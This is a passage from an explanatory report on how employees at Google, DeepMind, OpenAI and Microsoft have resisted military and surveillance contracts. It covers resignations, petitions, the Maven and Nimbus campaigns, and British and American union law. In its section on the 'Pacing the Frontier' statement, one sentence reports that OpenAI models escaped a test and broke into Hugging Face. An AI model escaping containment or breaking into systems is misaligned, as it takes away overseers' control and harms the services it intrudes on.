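Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, took longer to leave. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she began to object after returning from maternity leave in August 2025. Her main concern then was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. She wrote to her team, asked to discuss Nimbus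 at a meeting, and posted news articles in internal channels. A senior manager turned down her request for a discussion, and Liguori says the company deleted posts containing the word "genocide" under its rules against aggressive language.

The Pentagon deal finally led a Google DeepMind engineer to quit. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer expected the company's technology to do more good than harm.

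Liguori told Breese that she had believed in fighting from the inside, but that the mental strain had become too great. After her well-publicised resignation, Google made one concession, telling its British staff that it would not enforce a non-disparagement clause against former employees who criticised it. This made it safer to speak out after leaving, but did not restrict how the Pentagon or Israel could use Google's products.

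Liguori and Mayrhofer had little bargaining power because neither was essential to Gemini. People who choose socially useful projects may be especially likely to object to military work, but a company can lose them without delaying the model the military wants. Their resignations could still inform colleagues who had not heard of the contract, or make it harder to recruit people who want to do good.

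### Leaving to found a rival

Some people leave to build the product under their own rules. Dario Amodei and other senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements about how to develop AI safely. They gave up their influence inside OpenAI, but five years later they could decide what their own company would sell to the Pentagon.

Employees who leave together to found a rival company can have a much larger effect than those who resign in protest. Their old employer loses a team that already works well together and gains a competitor. A rival with stricter rules also gives people at other laboratories somewhere to go, which makes their threats to leave more credible.

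Employees who resign to found a rival laboratory soon depend on investors and large customers too, because computing power costs so much. Their laboratory also adds to the competition that companies cite when they loosen their rules.

Few employees can leave to start a competing company, because they need a reputation that attracts investors, colleagues willing to leave at the same time, and contracts that allow them to compete. Not every start-up founded by departing scientists challenges their old employer. Google, for example, owns a stake in Discovery Loop, so it benefits financially if Dean succeeds.

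### Non-competes, notice periods and unvested shares

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a period after leaving. Under garden leave, the employer keeps paying them during that time. DeepMind has imposed up to a year of paid leave on some senior researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). One former employee said a year was "forever in AI", because few companies want to hire someone who cannot start for so long. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively.

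These clauses weaken a researcher's threat to leave in two ways. They make it harder to line up another job, so management has more reason to think the researcher will stay. They also reduce the damage if the researcher leaves, because a rival cannot use their knowledge until some of it is out of date. Someone who only wants to stop contributing to military work may be better off with garden leave, since it pays them without requiring any work.

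British courts can enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable, whereas California treats such clauses as unenforceable and in 2023 extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. TechRepublic reported that some DeepMind researchers in Britain were considering a move to California for this reason. Employees who do the same work may therefore have quite different bargaining power depending on where they live.

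A long notice period gives the company time to find a successor and the departing employee time to hand over the work. Mayrhofer, for example, announced his resignation by mid-June but was due to serve notice until August. Threatening to leave immediately while a model is being trained would be more disruptive, but an employee with a three-month notice period usually cannot leave that quickly without breaking the contract.

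Unvested equity can give even people who are able to leave at once a reason to stay. Technology companies commonly pay part of a salary in shares that the employee receives in stages, often over four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. An engineer with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would forfeit $1.25 million by resigning after 18 months, or $2.5 million if the share price had doubled. Staff therefore lose more by leaving as the company becomes more successful, and a large government contract may be part of that success. Employees of a private company may also be unable to sell the shares they already own until the company arranges a sale or lists on the stock market.

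Money is probably less of an obstacle for a scientist as senior as Dean, who could afford to lose the shares and could find investors within days. Such people may stay for the work, since only a few companies have enough computers to train the most advanced models, and most of them now also sell to the Pentagon.

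## Petitions, open letters and workplace protests

An employee who signs a petition gives up much less than one who resigns, so far more people sign petitions. But a signature alone doesn't harm the company, because the people who sign usually keep working. Managers have to guess whether a petition will lead to problems such as bad publicity, resignations or trouble recruiting.

### The steps of a campaign

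Staff can't campaign against a contract until they learn of it, which a company can delay by selling through an intermediary or limiting negotiations to a few lawyers and salespeople. Hendrix (2026), in *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*, interviewed two people who had signed a petition about Google's work for American immigration agencies. One of them, a software engineer who gave only the name Alex, said everything they knew about this work came from the news.

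The people who know then have to tell their colleagues. A company-wide mailing list lets one person reach thousands of others in an afternoon, but Google closed many of its lists after the Maven protests. It also cut back its all-hands meetings, partly because of leaks. Angela, the other employee in Hendrix's interview, sits in a company café with a sign about immigration enforcement and waits for people to come over.

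To gather signatures, organisers need a demand that many people share and some assurance that signing is safe, which they can provide by offering anonymity. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that everyone who signed a letter about the dangers of Amazon's AI plans withheld their name. But managers cannot tell whether an anonymous list includes anyone they would hate to lose. Layoffs make people more cautious about signing, and foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their visas.

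Press coverage gets customers and politicians involved, but journalists need a document or a source to verify the story. Companies try to prevent leaks by imposing confidentiality rules and dismissing people who break them.

Management can then concede, argue, promise a review, punish the organisers or say nothing. Alex said Google's leaders mostly ignored questions about immigration and military contracts. The last answer he had heard was that Google worked with many agencies, including NASA on space exploration. About 1,500 people had signed the immigration petition by March 2026, and management could probably ignore them safely as long as they kept working.

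In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) argues that protests at large technology companies now succeed less often, partly because the companies retaliate more and partly because they sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from workers.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. By that December, people had labelled objects in about 150,000 still pictures. Software trained on these pictures flagged similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 to supply AI tools for this work. According to The Intercept (2018), it tried to conceal its role by going through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia.

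News of the military work spread inside Google in late February 2018, as Gizmodo (2018) later reported, and the press covered it within days. Google said in a statement quoted by Global News that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". It also said the software would save lives and spare people tedious work. Some employees thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to a killing. Others wanted Google to stay out of military work.

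Their letter to Sundar Pichai demanded that Google cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". By 4 April at least 3,100 people had signed, not quite 5% of the workforce, according to Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018). The number was close to 4,000 in mid-May and above 4,600 by the start of June, when a source told Firstpost that at least 13 people had resigned. *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Tarnoff, 2018), a magazine interview with one of the organisers, gives higher totals of nearly 5,000 signatures and "dozens" of resignations. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* describes an open letter in which more than 90 academics also called on Google to stop.

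Management argued back for three months. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended Maven at a staff meeting and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Google promised an ethics policy within weeks, but employees were still waiting for it in May. The company also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the Pentagon could keep using whatever Google did.

Google also told staff that Maven was "only" a $9 million project. On 31 May, The Intercept reported on internal emails in which executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. According to The Intercept (2019), they had also seen Maven as a way into other defence contracts. Employees now had reason to think that management had misled them about the project's size as well as its purpose.

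The next day, Greene told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Washington Times (2018) reported that she conceded the backlash had driven the decision. That admission makes Maven unusually good evidence that staff can change a company's decisions. One organiser quoted in the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 3* (2018) said the campaign had seemed to make little progress for months, then suddenly won.

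It was a limited win, though. Google let the contract expire rather than cancelling it, and kept working on Maven until March 2019. This broke no promise to the Pentagon, which did not punish the company. The AI Principles that followed only partly met the second demand, because they still allowed a good deal of military work. Some of today's campaigners seem to have forgotten this. Alex, for example, wrongly told Hendrix that the old principles had banned all military use of Google's AI.

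In October 2018, Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it "couldn’t be assured" that the work would fit its AI Principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. The missing certifications might have been enough to make it withdraw. Google had provisional clearance for data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, according to Firstpost. A company that expected to lose the bid could please its staff by withdrawing early, so JEDI is much weaker evidence of employees' influence than Maven.

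### A censored search engine for China

In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building a search engine for China, known internally as Project Dragonfly, that would leave out results the Chinese government censored. More than 1,400 employees signed a protest letter arguing that the project violated the AI Principles, which Google had adopted about two months earlier in response to the Maven campaign. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called the "forfeiture of our values". In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

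Fewer people signed this letter than the one about Maven, but they had powerful allies. Mike Pence, then the vice president, publicly told Google to stop, members of Congress from both parties criticised the plan, and human rights groups campaigned against it. Google had to give up a market it hoped to enter, but doing so did not risk angering the American government. The protest may well have been decisive, although it is hard to separate the employees' influence from the politicians' because both wanted the same thing.

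### Google's classified contract in 2026

In April 2026, when news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Google signed the contract anyway. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May. Management told staff in an internal memo that Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to.

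| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | Tools for analysing drone footage | A general-purpose model, for any lawful government purpose |
| When staff could object | During an 18-month contract that was due to expire | At the very end of secret negotiations, or after the signing |
| Signatures | 3,100 in early April, more than 4,600 by June | Close to 600 at first, around 1,000 by early May |
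| Position of rivals | Amazon and Microsoft dominated government cloud sales | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Likely cost of refusing | Future Pentagon business | Future Pentagon business, and perhaps exclusion from the supply chain |
| Google's answer | No renewal | No change to the contract |

Alphabet now employs more than 180,000 people, so a thousand signatures come from about half a percent of its workforce. By early April 2018, nearly ten times that share had signed the Maven letter. The closed mailing lists and fear of layoffs explain part of the difference. According to the researcher, Google had said so little about the deal that some employees had not heard of the letter.

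Secrecy also left the signers in 2026 less time. The Maven campaigners had a year before the contract ran out, and they only needed Google not to renew it. The 2026 signers had to stop a deal that was nearly complete, and afterwards they would have had to persuade Google to break or renegotiate it. By May, the researcher had come to hope only that leaders would "maybe at least commit to more transparency".

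Google's managers could point out that their competitors had already signed with the Pentagon. This argument probably mattered less than it seems to, because Google had competitors willing to work for the Pentagon in 2018 too. The government's punishment of Anthropic was probably a bigger change since 2018. Even if 5% of the workforce, or at least 9,000 people, had signed the letter, Google might have feared the government more than its employees.

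### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees had tried to address that fear in February, while the Pentagon was pressing several companies at once. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes a passage in which they accused the government of making each company afraid that its rival would give in. They thought this tactic could work only while people at the different companies didn't know one another's positions.

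The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They checked that each signer was a current employee and let signers hide their names from the public.

The number of signatures roughly tripled in about two days. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gave the first count, nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google. On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200. Engadget soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 28 February the list had 573 names from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). It then grew more slowly, to nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar put it at almost a thousand. OpenAI is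 far smaller than Google, so its 93 signatures may represent a larger share of its staff.

The letter's reasoning holds if Google and OpenAI each prefer refusing together to signing together, and hesitate only because being punished for refusing alone would be the worst outcome for either of them. Each will then refuse if it is confident that the other will, and a public letter can help build that confidence. The letter does not help if one company would rather win the contract that its rival has turned down, because learning that the rival will refuse then makes signing more attractive.

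Staff could also speak only for themselves, not for their executives. On 27 February, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and the company reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that same day. The signatures may have strengthened the protests that led OpenAI to amend its surveillance clause a few days later, but they did not achieve the letter's purpose, which was a joint refusal.

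### The employees' court brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in the California case. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case give the judge information or arguments. The employees argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness in AI and other fields (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity, so they did not need their employers' agreement.

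A brief depends more on its signers' expertise than on their number, and it goes to a judge, who has to make a decision. The thirty specialists were also credible because they worked for competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, but she might well have done so without the brief. The signers did not use the brief to ask Google or OpenAI to change anything, so Dean could help Anthropic defend its red lines in court without publicly demanding the same ones from Google.

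### No Tech for Apartheid and Project Nimbus

In April 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Sofia Liguori later tried to discuss at DeepMind. That October, Google and Amazon workers published an anonymous letter against it. Their protest grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a still-active campaign of workers and outside groups.

Google says that Nimbus serves civilian ministries and does not cover highly sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. However, in February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate credited the Nimbus cloud with helping Israeli forces in battle. The contract reportedly forbids the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or stopping because of a boycott. If so, even if protesters persuaded a Google executive, the company could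 not cut off the army without breaching the contract. The first term runs for seven years, so the companies may not have an easy chance to leave, like the one Google had with Maven, until about 2028.

The campaigners became more confrontational as letters and questions failed. In March 2024, Google fired an engineer who had interrupted a company event by shouting in protest. On 16 April, employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 workers and then about 20 more. The fired workers called this retaliation and said that some of them had not taken part, which Google denied. That June, more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon until the companies gave up Nimbus, which neither has done.

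The dismissals got the campaign more press coverage than its letters had, but they also removed organisers from the company and served as a warning to other employees. Abdalla nevertheless thinks technology workers are too moderate by historical standards. He argues for a "radical flank", a group whose tactics are extreme enough to make other protesters' demands look reasonable. The Nimbus sit-ins are a discouraging example of such tactics. Abdalla's ratings of how well different tactics work come from a handful of current and former employees who had taken part in protests. They agreed closely, but their agreement shows only what activists expect to work.

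### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A similar campaign at Microsoft, No Azure for Apartheid, is named after the company's cloud service. Hossam Nasr, one of its founders, worked on Azure and had not known that the Israeli military used it. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and Microsoft fired him by telephone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Microsoft also fired Joe Lopez, an engineer who interrupted the chief executive's keynote that month.

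On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered an outside review nine days later. Protesters camped on its campus that month, some occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several more employees. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's other business with the ministry continued.

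Microsoft's decision was narrower than the campaign's demand that it end all its contracts with the Israeli military. It was still a rare case of a large supplier withdrawing services from a military customer because of how the customer used them. Microsoft could do this partly because its terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could treat the matter as a breach of its rules rather than change its policy. Google's reported terms for Nimbus seem to give it less freedom to do the same.

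### What journalists contributed

The staff campaign at Microsoft had gone on for more than a year without ending any service, but the company acted 50 days after The Guardian's report. Smith publicly credited the newspaper. He said Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers had kept it from looking at the stored material, so the reporters had information that neither managers nor protesters could have obtained from the company's records.

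But the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in both the company and Israeli intelligence. An employee who quietly passed on a document may therefore have had more effect than one who interrupted a speech. The protests could still have mattered by making it harder for Microsoft to wait for attention to fade, though nobody outside the company can say how much they did.

With Maven, the contributions of employees and journalists are easier to tell apart. Employees spread the news internally before the press had it, and they kept the dispute going for three months, much longer than an ordinary news story would have lasted. Journalists told the public, and then published a figure of $250 million, taken from leaked emails, that undermined management's account.

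Abdalla's count of protests suggests that this kind of cooperation is common. He searched American newspapers up to March 2025 and found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, on subjects ranging from pay to war. Anonymous leaks to the media made up 22%, and petitions and other quiet internal protests another 22%. The method probably exaggerates the share of leaks, because leaks go directly to newspapers, which may never learn of an internal petition. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, either because companies cracked down or because editors lost interest.

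Press coverage and staff protest together are not always enough to end a contract. Reporters have published internal documents about the Nimbus contract since 2022, and employees have protested throughout, but it continues.

### From employers to the state

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signers were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The statement did not call for an immediate pause, propose a particular law or ask anything of the signers' employers.

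The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the list, 2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

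Some critics suspected that the companies wanted rules to keep out competitors, or were advertising how powerful their products were. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, rejects this. He signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believes the other signers he knows are sincere. But executives can support such a request more easily than a demand to turn down a contract. A company that slows down alone may lose its position to a less careful rival, while a rule that binds every company leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of employees' power over their employers, since several of the employers agreed with them.

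The statement also addressed how fast companies develop AI, not who may use it. The signers could expect little help on military use from the same government, which was insisting on access for every lawful purpose.

*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) describes an earlier appeal to a public authority. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to California's attorney general to oppose the company's restructuring. He had legal power over that transaction, whereas the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wrote to a government that had no such decision before it. He obtained conditions six months later, though the letter was only one of several pressures on him.

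In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety in effect replied to the companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to agree immediately among themselves on a framework for pacing development.

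## Unions and labour law

A company can lawfully ignore a petition from its staff. If it recognises a union, it has to negotiate, but usually only over a few subjects. Lawmakers chose those subjects with wages and working hours in mind, which makes it harder for AI staff to gain a say over military contracts through a union.

### What a union can do that a petition cannot

Recognition means an employer accepts a union as the representative of a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. The union negotiates for everyone in the unit, including people who never joined. In Britain, if the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, an independent tribunal called the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce. The employer must follow that procedure, but it doesn't have to accept the union's demands.

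If negotiations produce a collective agreement, a union in the United States can sue over a breach. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it states in writing that it is, but its terms can become part of each employee's contract. A right to refuse military work would be most useful as a term of those contracts, because an engineer could then bring a claim personally if the company punished them for using it.

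A British union can also call a strike, even if the employer doesn't recognise it, but it must ballot its members, give advance notice and have a dispute about employment. The Employment Rights Act 2025 loosened the rules. Unions now give ten days' notice rather than 14, and a successful ballot lasts for 12 months rather than six, according to *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The government's page on *Trade union requirements* says strikers are also protected from unfair dismissal however long the strike lasts. Employees who stop work on their own initiative, without a ballot, are normally breaking their contracts.

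### The drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionise in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The campaign became public in May 2026, about a week after news of Google's classified contract with the Pentagon. The Communication Workers Union announced that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition. DeepMind's other employees had no vote, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), so the result is weak evidence of support for a union among the whole staff.

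The organisers want Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI, and to restore the weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* reports that they are also likely to demand more openness about how customers will use Google's AI and some assurance about layoffs caused by automation.

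On 19 May Google declined to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The company offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management "refused to come to the table" and left the matter to human-resources staff who treated it as box-ticking. On 12 November the two unions applied to the CAC.

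Google DeepMind disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union and had acted in good faith and communicated openly throughout. "We have consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed," he said, adding that the company would take part in the process constructively.

On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described the ballot as upcoming. The organisers expect it within months, but no date is public.

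Estimates of the bargaining unit's size also differ. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn gives 1,200. Steinhorn's figure seems to cover the whole London office, which may include people outside the proposed unit. Google has to give the CAC a list of the workers concerned, so the committee should soon have an exact number.

### The recognition procedure

The CAC's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the rules for applications received from 30 October 2026, which include DeepMind's.

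| Stage | Current rule | At DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | The employer has 10 working days to answer | Google declined on 19 May and offered talks |
| Talks | 20 working days, or longer if both sides agree | No agreement |
| Application | The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the unit must belong to the union | Filed on 12 November |
| Acceptance | A panel of three decides within 10 working days, but can extend the deadline | No decision reported by 1 December |
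| Bargaining unit | 20 working days to agree on it, then 10 for the panel to decide; both periods can be extended | About 1,000 or 1,200 people |
| Ballot | The union needs a majority of the votes cast; the panel can skip the ballot if more than half the unit are members | Expected in the coming months |
| Bargaining procedure | The two sides agree on one, or the CAC imposes one | Not reached |

Two requirements for union recognition ended on 6 April 2026, according to the official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Unions no longer have to show at the start that most workers in the bargaining unit would probably support recognition, and they no longer need votes in favour from at least 40% of the unit. In a unit of 1,000 where 300 people vote, 151 votes in favour are now enough, whereas the old rule required at least 400.

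The same unit would need 100 union members, or 10%, for the application to proceed. Ministers can lower this threshold to as little as 2%, or 20 people, but the CAC's guide still gives 10%. Lewis Silkin points out that a union with so few members would have trouble organising a strike that hurt the employer. DeepMind's organisers seem aware of this, since they told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would vote.

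The Act also makes it harder for an employer to influence the result. People who join the company after the application arrives cannot vote, so the employer cannot dilute the union's support by hiring. Once the CAC accepts an application, neither side may threaten workers or offer them money for their votes. If an employer does so and then ignores an order to remedy it, the CAC can declare the union recognised without a ballot.

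Most applications pass the acceptance stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), but the later stages can be slow. Even if the panel had accepted DeepMind's application on the original deadline, around 26 November, a dispute over the bargaining unit could last until mid-January. The same CWU branch and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could not agree on whether the bargaining unit for British staff should include managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025 and learned only in June 2026 that it had failed, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026).

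Earlier applications and rival unions can also hinder an application. If the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) accepts an application, the same union cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years. The CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by Unite and the CWU concerning Google UK. The unions have since applied again, so they presumably think the three-year bar does not apply to them.

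Another union, Prospect, is now recruiting at Google. In November, Google agreed to let Prospect into its British offices, three days after a new legal right of access took effect (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. If Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for even one person in the DeepMind unit before the CAC accepted the application, the CAC would have to reject it. There is no sign that Google plans to do so.

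### Pay, hours and holidays

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that staff can bargain over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts the company takes or which technologies they work on. DeepMind is right that the CAC can force Google to discuss only pay, hours and holidays. Lewis Silkin confirms that the 2025 Act did not change this list or give unions a veto. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also asked for bargaining only on "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Winning the ballot would therefore not oblige Google to discuss the Pentagon contract.

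But Google can agree to discuss other subjects. A CAC notice, *Method Agreed*, describes statutory bargaining as covering the three subjects "and any other matters agreed by the parties". Ashfords' *A guide to trade union reforms under Employment Rights Act 2025* lists workplace policies, staffing and organisational change among the subjects that collective bargaining can cover. The two sides can still reach a voluntary agreement after the unions apply, up to a late stage before the ballot.

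Such an agreement could give the union advance notice of government contracts, or seats on the committee that reviews them. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain influence by taking part in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even by having a seat on Alphabet's board. Google would probably resist giving a union any say in its choice of customers. A right to refuse work is a more modest demand, and it fits labour law better because it concerns what an individual employee has to do.

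A right to refuse military work may be of little use to most DeepMind staff, because Google says that it gives the Pentagon access to existing models rather than building custom ones. If the right covered only work done specially for the military, most staff would never use it. If it covered all work that might help the military, it would include almost everything they do on Gemini. Google would be unlikely to accept that, and staff who used the right would probably have to give up their main job.

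To win more than the law requires, the union would have to make a concession, such as accepting a smaller pay rise, or threaten a strike. Campaigners have talked about "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance. Employees also told Steinhorn that DeepMind worried about losing staff and had made no layoffs for years. This suggests a strike would hurt the company, although Google could move some of the work to its American laboratories.

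A strike against the Pentagon contract itself might be unlawful. British law protects unions from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay or the allocation of work. In 1977 a union threatened to stop the BBC's broadcast of the FA Cup final from reaching South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled against the union because the dispute was not about its members' jobs. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested the result might have been different if the union had asked for a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

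DeepMind's organisers are asking for much the same kind of term, so a strike over the right to refuse would have a better chance in court than one over the contract. But in 1982 another senior judge, Lord Cross, warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding that the employer add a term to workers' contracts. A judge who thought the real aim was to end Google's military work might still stop the strike.

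### Which protests American law protects

The organisers hope that British staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their campaign. But most employees of the large American laboratories work in the United States, where the main law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not the employees have a union. This usually means that employees act together, or one acts for others, over something connected with their work. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union workers who had been fired after walking out of a freezing machine shop.

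The law is less helpful to people who object to how customers use a product. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that employees could campaign on wider political questions that affected them as workers, but that some causes were too remote from their jobs for the Act to protect. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, considered the case of nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline. It decided that the Act did not protect the call, because they had complained on behalf of the residents rather than about their own working conditions. An engineer who objects that Gemini may help to kill foreigners is in a similar position. (Whistleblower laws may protect some reports of danger, but under different rules.)

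Criticism of the product can also count as disloyalty. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute with the station, but the leaflets didn't mention it.

Employees therefore have a better case if they connect their objection to their jobs. They might ask not to be transferred to weapons work, or complain that the company assigned them to it without telling them. Even then, the Act generally doesn't protect employees who occupy the employer's premises and refuse to leave, or who refuse some tasks while drawing pay for the rest. The second rule would be a problem for a research strike in California if staff stopped work only on Gemini.

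A recognised American union can require an employer to negotiate over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which is broader than the British list. But the Supreme Court wrote in 1981 that decisions about "product type and design" normally affect employment too indirectly for compulsory bargaining. The choice of customers would probably be exempt for the same reason.

The Act also excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone, whatever their job title, who has authority to use independent judgement in at least one of several ways, such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing other employees. The Act may protect a senior engineer who only gives technical advice, but may not protect one who decides who works on what. The courts also exclude managers who help to make company policy, so the Act would almost certainly not have protected someone as senior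 as Jeff Dean.

### Complaints over the dismissals at Google

After Google dismissed about 50 people over the Nimbus sit-ins of April 2024, the workers filed a charge with the labour board. They alleged that they had taken part in a peaceful protest connected with their working conditions, or that Google thought they had. Google said it had dismissed people who disrupted its offices.

A charge only starts an investigation. If the board's lawyers find merit in it, they issue a formal complaint, which goes to a judge and then, if either side appeals, to the board's members. The board can order a company to reinstate workers and pay their lost wages, but cannot fine it for dismissing them. More than two and a half years later, no ruling on the charge appears to be public. For most of 2025 the board had too few members to decide any cases, though its staff could still investigate.

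The main weaknesses in the workers' case are that they were protesting mainly about a contract with Israel and that some of them had occupied a senior executive's office. Some workers say Google dismissed them by mistake. They may win sympathy more easily, but they would still have to show that the Act protected the protest Google associated them with.

An earlier dispute came closer to establishing whether the Act protects this kind of protest. In 2019 Google dismissed several employees who had campaigned against its possible work for US Customs and Border Protection, among other things. The board's acting general counsel concluded in 2021 that some of these dismissals were arguably unlawful. The parties settled privately the following year, so the board never decided whether the Act covered employees' objections to their employer's customer.

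### The Alphabet Workers Union

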